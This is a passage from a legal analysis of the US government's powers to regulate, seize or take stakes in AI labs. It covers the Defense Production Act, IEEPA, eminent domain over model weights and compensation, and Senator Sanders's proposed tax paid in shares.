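AI labs could use the same protection. Rivals that agreed among themselves to limit their models' capabilities, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed, would risk an antitrust case. A voluntary agreement under the Act might allow them to share security methods, pool computers or observe common limits, if the government could connect the work to national defense. This part of the Act is closest to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner described, but every company would have to consent and could presumably leave if its managers changed their minds.

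### The expiry date

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, but the temporary powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and, in the annual defense policy law passed in December 2025, to 30 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, four sections don't expire, including 50 U.S.C. 4558, which covers voluntary agreements. A lapse would therefore end the power to place rated orders but leave the voluntary agreement provision in force.

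The Act's next extension very probably came in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September. A draft of 2 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry to 11 December. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes the signed law as extending "a broad range of programs" without listing the DPA, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a cybersecurity law in the same part of the draft did get the December date.

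A longer renewal is waiting in the House. Members of both parties introduced H.R. 7688 on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat, and the Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none on 4 March, according to FastDemocracy's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would extend the Act to September 2031 and change Title I in several ways, as the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), sets out:

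- The president could use the powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- He would have to deem an order "necessary", where he can now call it "necessary or appropriate".
- Control over the civilian distribution of a material could last one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that national defense required it.
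- The maximum fine for defying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

The emergency condition might protect labs less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service expects it to narrow Title I as a whole, but the bill adds it to the subsection on civilian distribution. If that subsection is read narrowly, the Pentagon could still place a rated order with a lab, or try to remove the lab's usage limits, without an emergency. Even if it is read broadly, the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

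Another clause could leave labs worse off by letting officials waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If AI models counted as critical technologies, the rules that let a company reject some rated orders might be among the first they waive.

The bill had no companion in the Senate by 13 August. In June its supporters drafted the Title I changes as an amendment to the House's annual defense policy bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The House has since passed that bill, but it is not clear whether it includes the amendment. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, by 50 votes to 46.

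On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill and another stopgap in one package. He said negotiations were continuing, as Rosenberg and Rainey reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026). The White House had suggested a stopgap lasting until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. H.R. 7688 will expire unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, when Democrats take control of the House. If no extension of the DPA passes by 11 December, the president will be unable to place a rated order with anyone, including AI labs, until Congress renews Title I.

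## How far do emergency economic powers reach?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is permanent law, so a president could still use it if the DPA lapsed. It lets the president freeze property and forbid business dealings in which a foreign state or one of its nationals has an interest. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place it and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from which it branched, at the center of the modern American sanctions system. It would work well for blocking an AI lab's dealings but poorly for acquiring the lab or its assets.

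### Declaring an emergency

Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and he may use the powers only to deal with it. A foreign intelligence service stealing model weights would easily qualify. A president who feared that a lab's own model was unsafe would have more trouble, because the danger would arise inside the United States. He might still win in court, since the government maintains that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency.

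Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* explains. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Dozens of emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are still in effect, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it when he acts, but he doesn't need its approval.

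### Blocking and vesting

Most sanctions work by blocking, or freezing, property. The owner keeps title to it but cannot sell, move or use it without the government's permission, usually a license. The president may also investigate, prohibit, cancel, or "direct and compel" dealings, and demand records and sworn reports about them. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a lab with billion-dollar contracts could face a far larger penalty than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

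Vesting goes further and transfers title in seized property to the government. Congress added a vesting power to IEEPA in October 2001, which the president may use only if the United States is fighting in an armed conflict, or if a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it. Even then, he may take only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used the power on 20 March 2003 to vest the Iraqi government's frozen bank funds in the US Treasury, and said he intended them to help rebuild Iraq.

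An American lab is not a foreign organization, so the government can't use the vesting clause to take its property, even in wartime. It could take at most the shares of a foreign investor who had helped attack the country.

Officials might instead use the blocking clause to order the lab to "transfer" the weights to a federal agency. The clause allows the president to compel a transfer of property in which a foreign national has any interest. But if that already let him take title for the government, Congress would have had little reason to add a separate vesting power in 2001, or to attach conditions to it.

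### A lab with one foreign shareholder

Suppose a fund owned by a foreign government holds 3 percent of an American lab, and the lab also has customers in the fund's home country. Relations with that country break down, and the president declares an emergency over its efforts to acquire American AI.

| Asset or dealing | What the president could do | What the government would gain |
|---|---|---|
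| The fund's shares | Bar the fund from selling them or collecting dividends | No title, because the fund still owns them |
| Sales to customers in that country | Forbid the sales and stop the payments | Nothing it could use, though the lab loses revenue |
| Chips that secure a loan from a bank there | Bar the lab from selling or moving them | No title and no right to run them |
| Training data licensed from a publisher there | Forbid dealings under the license | No license of its own |
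| Weights that the lab alone owns | Probably nothing, if the 3 percent stake is the only foreign link | No copy and no title |

The last row is the most open to dispute. Under ordinary company law, a shareholder owns shares, not the company's assets, so the fund has no direct interest in the weights. The government would argue that the statute covers "any interest" and sets no minimum. The Treasury's own practice weakens that argument, since it generally treats a company as blocked when sanctioned owners together hold at least half of it. A president could abandon that practice, but would then be claiming power over almost any large American company, because most have some foreign shareholders.

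If the government froze the whole lab, the company could not pay its researchers or its cloud provider without a license, so its work would stop. The government would still have no copy of the weights and no one to run them.

Licenses give officials a way to bargain. The Treasury could freeze the lab, then license it to keep operating on conditions such as buying out the fund or admitting government security staff. A company days away from missing payroll might accept demanding conditions. They would still have to address the foreign threat in the declaration, and it is hard to see how requiring the lab to remove a model's safeguards would do that.

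### Information and the TikTok cases

IEEPA doesn't allow the president to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

Courts relied on these exemptions in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump had issued an order against the app under IEEPA that August, and the Commerce Department prepared to remove it from American app stores and later to forbid the hosting services it relied on. TikTok sued in Washington, and three people who earned money from their videos sued in Philadelphia. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to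 start. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the wider restrictions on 30 October, and Nichols did the same in December.

The government had argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not the videos. Both judges thought cutting off the app would probably regulate the videos indirectly, which the statute also prohibits. These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and the Biden administration withdrew the order in 2021 before an appeals court ruled. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok's ownership, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

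An AI lab could make a similar argument if a president banned it from serving customers abroad. A model's written answers look like information in the ordinary sense, but weights are a harder case. The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", which helps the lab. However, everything on the statute's list is something people read, watch or listen to, so a judge might see weights as closer to a machine part.

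The exemption has gaps as well. It protects only imports and exports, so it wouldn't help a lab that wanted to move weights between two American data centers. It also doesn't cover acts that the espionage laws prohibit or exports controlled under two older provisions. Congress repealed those provisions in 2018 without updating the exemption's reference to them, so it is uncertain how the exclusion applies to newer export controls.

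### The tariff ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its fullest recent reading of IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs, including at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that those words covered tariffs of any size for any length of time. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three.

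A majority of the justices agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that IEEPA lists many specific powers and that taxing is not among them. When Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits. No earlier president had read IEEPA as authorizing tariffs. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate opinion, counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the clause, and apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue.

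Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the case didn't need it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, objected that the Court had never applied the doctrine in foreign affairs. A lab that cited the ruling as a major questions precedent would therefore be relying on the reasoning of three of the nine justices. Roberts's rejection of an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes would help the lab. But on foreign affairs, he confined his answer to tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime.

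The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* draws the broad lesson that the only question left is what Congress actually authorized. That fairly describes how the majority approached this statute, but Roberts's caution leaves a president some room to argue that courts should read other foreign-affairs powers more broadly.

Freezing the foreign fund's shares would be legally safe after this ruling. The majority accepted that presidents regularly use IEEPA to sanction foreigners and to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a phrase that fits a lab with customers abroad. Using IEEPA to run the lab would be riskier, because the statute doesn't mention managing a company and hasn't been used that way in its nearly fifty years.

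Government lawyers might argue that a president who can shut down a lab's foreign business must also be able to do something milder, such as supervise it. The Court rejected much the same argument about tariffs, which are milder than a total ban on imports, saying that tariffs differ from the powers the statute lists "in kind, not degree". But the lawyers would have one advantage they lacked in the tariff case, because the statute lets a president "direct and compel" the "use" of property with a foreign interest. A court would have to decide how much those words cover.

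### The Iranian assets

The strongest precedent for a broad reading is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, sued for about $3.4 million that it said Iran owed it for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. A court attached property belonging to Iranian banks, setting it aside to pay a possible judgment.

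The hostages came home in January 1981 under an agreement that moved American companies' claims to an international tribunal. Carter canceled the attachments and ordered banks to transfer Iran's assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One billion dollars was to go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards. President Reagan then suspended the companies' lawsuits.

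The U.S. Supreme Court upheld all of this. It found that IEEPA's words "compel", "nullify" and "transfer" authorized Carter's orders about the assets, and it described frozen property as a "bargaining chip" for dealing with a hostile country. The Court also allowed the suspension of lawsuits, which IEEPA didn't authorize, largely because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of such claims with foreign governments.

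Dames & Moore v. Regan shows that a president can do more under IEEPA than freeze property, so a lawyer trying to compel a transfer of weights would begin with that case. The comparison is weak because the money belonged to Iran, whereas a lab owns its weights outright. Dames & Moore had only a claim on the money, obtained under a license that the government could revoke at any time, so the Court found that canceling the attachments was not a taking. The Court left open whether suspending the lawsuits was a taking, and said the company could seek compensation in the Court of Claims. It also said in 1981 that it was not setting general guidelines for later cases, and in 2026 the majority called the 1981 opinion "exceedingly narrow".

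### Communications facilities in war

One other emergency law, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, does allow the government to occupy private facilities and requires no foreign interest. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls it "little used and largely forgotten". The U.S. Congress extended it to telephone and telegraph facilities in January 1942 because the power that Woodrow Wilson had used over them in 1918 was no longer in force.

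Section 706 lets the president use its powers over radio stations in wartime or a national emergency. To use them over wire communication, which includes cables, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 47*. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section 706 powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, without making this distinction. After such a proclamation, the president may close a wire facility, remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control it. His control must end within six months after the war or threat is over. The president decides what compensation is just, and an owner who disagrees receives 75 percent of that sum and can sue for more.

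Whether a data center counts as a "facility or station for wire communication" is unsettled. The definition in the *Communications Act 1934* covers apparatus and services "incidental to" transmission by wire, including the receipt and delivery of messages. A data center that answers users' questions receives and delivers messages over cables, so the government could plausibly claim it. A data center that trains a model mostly computes and uses its outside connection comparatively little. Its owner could argue that the definition doesn't fit because the communication is incidental to the computing, not the other way around. The law also provides for suspending the rules that apply to wire facilities, which suggests that Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind.

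If the government won that argument, it could use the building and machines for the length of the crisis. Section 706 doesn't mention the files stored on the machines, and a lab would insist that it still owned the model weights.

A president might not need the data center itself to count as a wire facility, because the cables that connect it to the outside world do on any reading. He could close those cables during a threat of war. That would stop thieves from copying the weights over the network and cut users off from the model, but the lab would keep the building, the machines and the weights.

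## Can code and model weights be taken by eminent domain, and at what price?

The emergency laws let a president freeze, close or borrow property, but none clearly makes the government the owner of a lab's weights. Eminent domain could, because it is the power to take private property outright. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires public use and just compensation, and officials also need a law that authorizes the taking. If the government meets all three conditions, the owner cannot refuse to sell.

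### Purpose and authority

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Connecticut city could take 15 properties from nine owners who refused to sell. None of the properties was in poor condition. The city planned to redevelop 90 acres and lease some of the land to a private developer, and the rent under discussion was $1 a year for 99 years. The Court read "public use" to mean public purpose and deferred to the city's judgment that the plan would help the local economy. The owners would have won if the city's real aim had been to benefit a particular private party.

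National defense is a more traditional public use than waterfront offices, so a lab would rarely win by arguing that a taking lacked a public use, though a transfer to an international body raises separate questions. Even giving the weights to a rival might qualify. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court found a public use in a law that let pesticide makers rely on a competitor's test data. The competitors benefited most directly, but Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get products to consumers sooner.

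Authority is the harder condition to meet. A state statute specifically allowed New London to use eminent domain for economic development, but no federal statute does the same for AI models. Existing federal condemnation law mainly covers land. An agency with the power and money to acquire a site could probably condemn a data center, but it would struggle to use that power to take the files on the machines.

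Congress could fill the gap with a short law naming model weights, code and training data. Without one, a lab should challenge the government's authority before it disputes compensation, because it has a better chance of getting an injunction that way.

### Patents and copyrights

If the government uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims under 28 U.S.C. 1498, but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same rule covers contractors that act for the government with its consent. A company building a model for a national project could therefore use a rival's patented training method, and the rival's claim would be against the United States. The statute doesn't apply to claims arising in a foreign country, so partner governments would need their own legal basis.

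Section 1498 is of limited use to a government that wants a lab's technology, because it covers the use of things officials already have and doesn't make anyone hand anything over. Officials can read a patent, but the section doesn't give them access to source code on a lab's own servers. Weights probably fall outside the section. As Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, they come out of a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires. A new algorithm may also be excluded as an abstract idea, which patents don't cover.

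Lawyers also disagree about whether the Takings Clause protects patents. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court decision that rejected constitutional claims for government infringement, and a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that called patents "public franchises". But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court approvingly quoted an 1882 opinion that the government cannot use a patented invention without just compensation. The disagreement matters little as long as owners can recover money under section 1498.

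### Is copying a taking?

Trade secret law is the main legal protection for weights, and *Monsanto* is the leading case on the taking of trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess other companies' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognized by state law are property under the Takings Clause.

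The date of Monsanto's submissions determined whether the agency had taken that property. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. There was no guarantee before then. Afterward, the statute specified how the agency would use companies' data, and Monsanto submitted its data anyway.

*Horne* covers property that officials can carry away. A federal program required California raisin growers to give up 47 percent of one year's crop and 30 percent of the next, free of charge. The Horne family turned away the government's trucks, so the government fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a civil penalty. The Court held that the government has a "categorical duty" to pay for personal property it takes, just as it does for land. The owner doesn't have to prove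 any particular degree of economic harm.

If officials seized the drives that held a lab's only copy of its weights, that would probably be a taking under *Horne*. They would more likely copy the files and leave the originals. The government would then argue that the lab had lost nothing, since it could still sell access to the model. *Monsanto* largely rebuts that argument. The value of a secret lies in keeping others from using it, and the Court called it "irrelevant" that Monsanto could still use its own data after disclosure.

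The government has a stronger defense if it keeps its copy secret. *Monsanto* was about data that could reach competitors or the public, whereas the lab might lose no customers except the military if the copy stays on a closed military network. It is also uncertain whether the strict rule in *Horne* applies to files. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a claim of outright appropriation over a trade secret. But he was writing about a law that requires public disclosure, which destroys a secret without transferring it to anyone. Officials who copy weights to run the model get what the lab sells, so the lab would have a stronger claim. A court would probably find a taking, and the government's secrecy would then mostly affect the price.

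A lab must also show that it has a secret. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because the company had described its secrets only in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Appeal judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case in November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). A lab could easily identify a file of weights, but it would have to be much more specific about its unpublished training methods. It could not claim that weights it had already released to the public were secret.

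### How a court sets the price

Compensation is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court defined this as the value a buyer would pay for. The owner gets nothing extra for an attachment to the property that no buyer would share, or for what the property is worth to the government. A lab could not demand more money because its model would give the United States a large military advantage. Under an earlier case cited in *Horne*, a court may also disregard a price rise caused by speculation about what the government will have to pay.

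Nobody regularly buys and sells the weights of leading models, so a court would have to estimate the price. In *Kimball Laundry*, Justice Frankfurter called such an estimate "a guess, as well informed as possible". License fees would be the best evidence. Defense Department contracts might supply some of them, since the department normally negotiates for the rights it needs in AI systems, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. The cost of training a similar model is weaker evidence, because a model can lose value long before it earns that cost back. Leading models depreciate within months, when newer ones appear, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The government could pay much less for the same weights if it waited until a rival had released a better model.

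Courts calculate compensation differently when a takeover is temporary. The army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who ran the company stayed on as manager. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The Supreme Court approved both sums but held that the government also owed whatever a buyer would have paid for temporary control of the laundry's customer business, because the family had no other way to serve those customers.

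An owner who loses only a building usually gets no compensation for lost customers, because the business can move. If the government took a single data center, a lab might also be able to move by renting computers elsewhere. If the government took over the lab's offices, computers and models, the lab would be in much the same position as the laundry.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a lab would sell for $100 billion on the open market. A cloud company would pay $2 billion to license the lab's current model for a year, and the lab expects $8 billion in profit from that model before newer ones replace it.

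| Government action | Calculation | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forced license: copy the weights, keep them secret and use them for a year | The ordinary license fee | $2 billion |
| One-year takeover: run the whole lab, then return it | $4 billion in rent for machines, code and models, $1 billion for unusual damage, and $5 billion for a year's control of the customer business | $10 billion |
| Outright purchase: keep the whole business | Market value on the day of the taking | $100 billion |

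The license is cheap because the lab keeps its customers. If the government gave the weights to competitors, the lab would lose its advantage and could claim something closer to $8 billion. A joint project would also have to pay again for each new model it wanted.

The takeover could cost the lab far more than the government pays. If customers worth $15 billion left for good, the lab would get only $5 billion for them, because *Kimball Laundry* limits the award to the value of temporary control. Operating losses would be a separate dispute, on which the justices split in *Pewee Coal*. If the government kept a copy of the weights after returning the lab, it would probably owe a license fee as well. The Treasury would recover some of the rent through income tax, since the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trucking company owed ordinary income tax on its compensation for a wartime takeover.

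Buying the real industry would cost much more than this example suggests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, so all of it would be worth about $5 trillion.

### Where the money comes from

An owner who wants compensation from the United States usually sues under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court lifted an injunction because the company could still sue under the Act and so had not yet been denied compensation. The process is slow. The government took the Kimballs' laundry in 1942, and in 1949 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more work on the price.

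If a lab won its lawsuit, the money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit that pays judgments against the government when no other fund is available. Congress wouldn't have to vote on the payment, even if it ran to billions of dollars. That may tempt an administration to take the weights first and settle the lawsuit out of the fund.

Officials who took a lab's weights without money from Congress to pay for them could violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids unfunded spending commitments unless another law authorizes them. Knowing violations can be crimes. The Judgment Fund pays for court judgments and settlements, not planned purchases. Courts are also reluctant to read vague statutes as authorizing takings that taxpayers would have to pay for. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused to read a communications law as letting regulators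 give competitors space inside telephone companies' buildings, partly because that reading would expose the Treasury to large and unforeseen claims. A lab would make the same argument if the government used an old statute to take its weights, and the prospect of owing $100 billion in compensation would strengthen that argument.

### Regulating first and buying later

Congress could try to lower the price by regulating the labs before it bought them. If a new safety law banned civilian sales of the most capable models, a hypothetical lab's market value might fall from $100 billion to $60 billion. The government could then offer $60 billion.

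The lab would argue that the ban itself took $40 billion of its property. Courts usually judge such claims by the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider the economic harm, how far the rule upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. A loss of 40 percent would not by itself win the case. The Court has also warned owners of personal property that new regulation might make it worthless, but it does not apply that warning when the government takes the property for itself.

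The developer's reasonable expectations would probably decide the case. Hattingh argues that developers in a young industry should expect regulation, and that rules made now will shape what they can reasonably expect later. A lab that trained a model after Congress had announced a licensing system would have a weaker claim than one whose model was already on sale by then.

The government would have more trouble if the ban looked like a way to lower the price. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned purchase, so the government might still owe $100 billion. A safety law that Congress applied to every developer years before anyone proposed a purchase would be much easier to defend than a ban on one lab a month before the government bought it.

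Congress might also try to avoid paying by requiring every lab to deposit its weights with the government in return for a license to operate. *Monsanto* supports this to some extent, because companies that knew the terms and submitted their data anyway had no claim. But *Horne* limits the argument. The government argued that the family could avoid giving up raisins by growing something else, and the Court answered that selling produce is not a special government benefit, distinguishing it from the permits to sell dangerous chemicals in *Monsanto*.

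The government would compare a powerful AI model to a pesticide, a comparison that has become easier to make. But Monsanto had to hand over information about its product's hazards, not the product itself. A court would probably accept a license condition requiring safety test results, and might accept one letting inspectors examine the weights. A condition that let the government keep the weights and use them for its own purposes would look like acquiring property without paying for it.

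## Can a government take ownership through shares?

A government that took a whole lab by eminent domain would have to pay for all of it. Taking a stake costs less and leaves the company running. The government could negotiate for shares, levy a tax payable in stock, or demand shares in return for a rescue. The terms determine how much control the government gets. An ordinary shareholder votes on directors and on major steps such as mergers, and can inspect some company records for a proper purpose. Directors decide almost everything else and see far more of the company's information.

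### Deals with companies

The Trump administration holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals, including some for warrants (rights to buy shares later), and estimates total spending at about $30 billion. Analysts say many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

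In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government about 9.9 percent of its stock for $8.9 billion, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. Most of the money came from grants that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law authorizes grants, loans and loan guarantees for chip plants but doesn't mention buying shares. The Commerce Department's best textual support for the purchase is probably a clause that lets it enter into "other transactions".

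The Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The company cited section 303 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in its filings. That section lets the president "make provision" for purchases and subsidies, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it does not explicitly authorize equity investments. Preferred stock usually carries few votes until its owner converts it into common shares. The Pentagon's contracts with MP probably matter more, because they guarantee the company a minimum price for ten years and commit the Pentagon to buying the output of a new magnet plant.

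The government paid nothing for its special share in U.S. Steel. It got the share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Section 721 of the DPA lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, so he could demand conditions for letting this one through. Three months later U.S. Steel dropped a plan to wind down work at an Illinois mill after the administration objected. A president would have no such opening with a lab that wasn't seeking a foreign buyer or investor. (Chinese state bodies hold comparable "special management shares" in some technology firms.)

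| Holding | Votes | Board seats | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 9.9 percent | The government must vote with Intel's board on most matters | None | None |
| U.S. Steel, one special share | No ordinary votes | One director | Plant closures, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad |
| AIG in 2008, 79.9 percent | A controlling majority | Enough votes to choose the board | Anything that needs shareholder approval |
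| Sanders's bill, 50 percent | Half of every class of shares | As many as those shares can elect | Anything that needs a majority |

The Intel stake did not give the government any special right to information either. A director appointed by the government would see confidential material, but would normally owe loyalty to the company and so could not freely pass it on to officials.

### The talks with AI labs

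On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that he would soon meet "all the big" AI companies to discuss the public taking "pieces" of them. The companies' leaders learned of the meeting from those remarks, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In early 2025 Sam Altman had pitched Trump the idea of handing over OpenAI shares, and he raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before the announcement.

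In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a CNBC estimate that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. On 28 September Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

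None of the completed deals that CBS News describes is with a leading lab. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems, including insider trading charges. Under an order he signed on 2 June, labs can volunteer their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). If the government traded a lab's shares after such a review, it could face the same insider trading problem because it would know things that other investors did not.

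The government may lack the authority to accept shares even as a gift. The Government Corporation Control Act bars a federal agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. A passive 5 percent holding probably wouldn't break that rule, but taking control of a lab and using it to run a national project might.

### A tax paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies to give the government shares without negotiation. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, including developers whose models took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and many data center owners, chipmakers and robotics firms. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue 100 million new ones to the Treasury, regardless of its charter. An investor who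 had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The company would also owe the government one share for every share it later issued, including shares for employees. A company that gave the government fewer shares than it owed would have to raise the government's holding to 60 percent.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block any measure that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. The directors it chose could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

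Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout would give each American more than $1,000. Roll Call noted in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, and the president could veto it.

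### Is it a tax or a taking?

The bill calls the levy an excise tax. The label matters because a tax ordinarily isn't a taking, so the government owes no compensation. Courts also rarely strike down a tax for being too high.

Supporters also have a precedent for collecting a tax in goods. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland take a share of oyster packers' empty shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a tax collected in company shares would work the same way.

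The Supreme Court has since narrowed that precedent in *Horne*, the raisin case, where the government relied on the oyster ruling and lost. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that wild oysters had belonged to the state, while raisins were the growers' property. Sanders's bill declares AI "a public resource" built from humanity's books, songs and code. Under that description, a lab would look more like an oyster packer. But a court would not have to accept Congress's description, and a lab would point to the billions it spent on computers and researchers.

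The government would add that it was not taking anyone's existing shares, because the company would issue new ones. That is formally true, but the old shareholders' claim on the business and share of the votes would be cut in half. The levy would look much more like an ordinary tax if companies could pay in cash. Congress could easily add that option, but the government might then raise a great deal of money without gaining any control of the companies.

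The Constitution creates a further problem, because Congress must apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. If a state has 12 percent of the people, its taxpayers must pay 12 percent of the tax. Direct taxes include taxes on land and, since a Supreme Court decision of 1895, taxes on personal property. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from apportionment, but Sanders's levy doesn't depend on income. A levy on AI companies could hardly be apportioned this way, because so many of them are in California.

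Excise taxes on an activity need no apportionment. The government would argue that it was taxing the business of AI, and it could cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), which upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. Between 1916 and 1945 Congress also taxed many companies on the value of their capital stock, and courts treated that tax as an excise. However, the tax took only around 0.1% of that value, far less than half the company.

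A lab would reply that the levy depends on what the company is worth, not on what it does. Two labs with the same receipts could owe $5 billion and $50 billion because investors valued them differently. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the shareholders of foreign companies but said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax holdings or net worth. The government has a respectable argument on apportionment. Its case is weaker on the demand for voting shares with no option to pay cash, which today's Court might well call a taking.

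### Shares as the price of a rescue

A lab that ran out of money would have little bargaining power. Fortune (2026) calls a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Governments have often taken shares in failing companies, as European states did with banks and energy suppliers.

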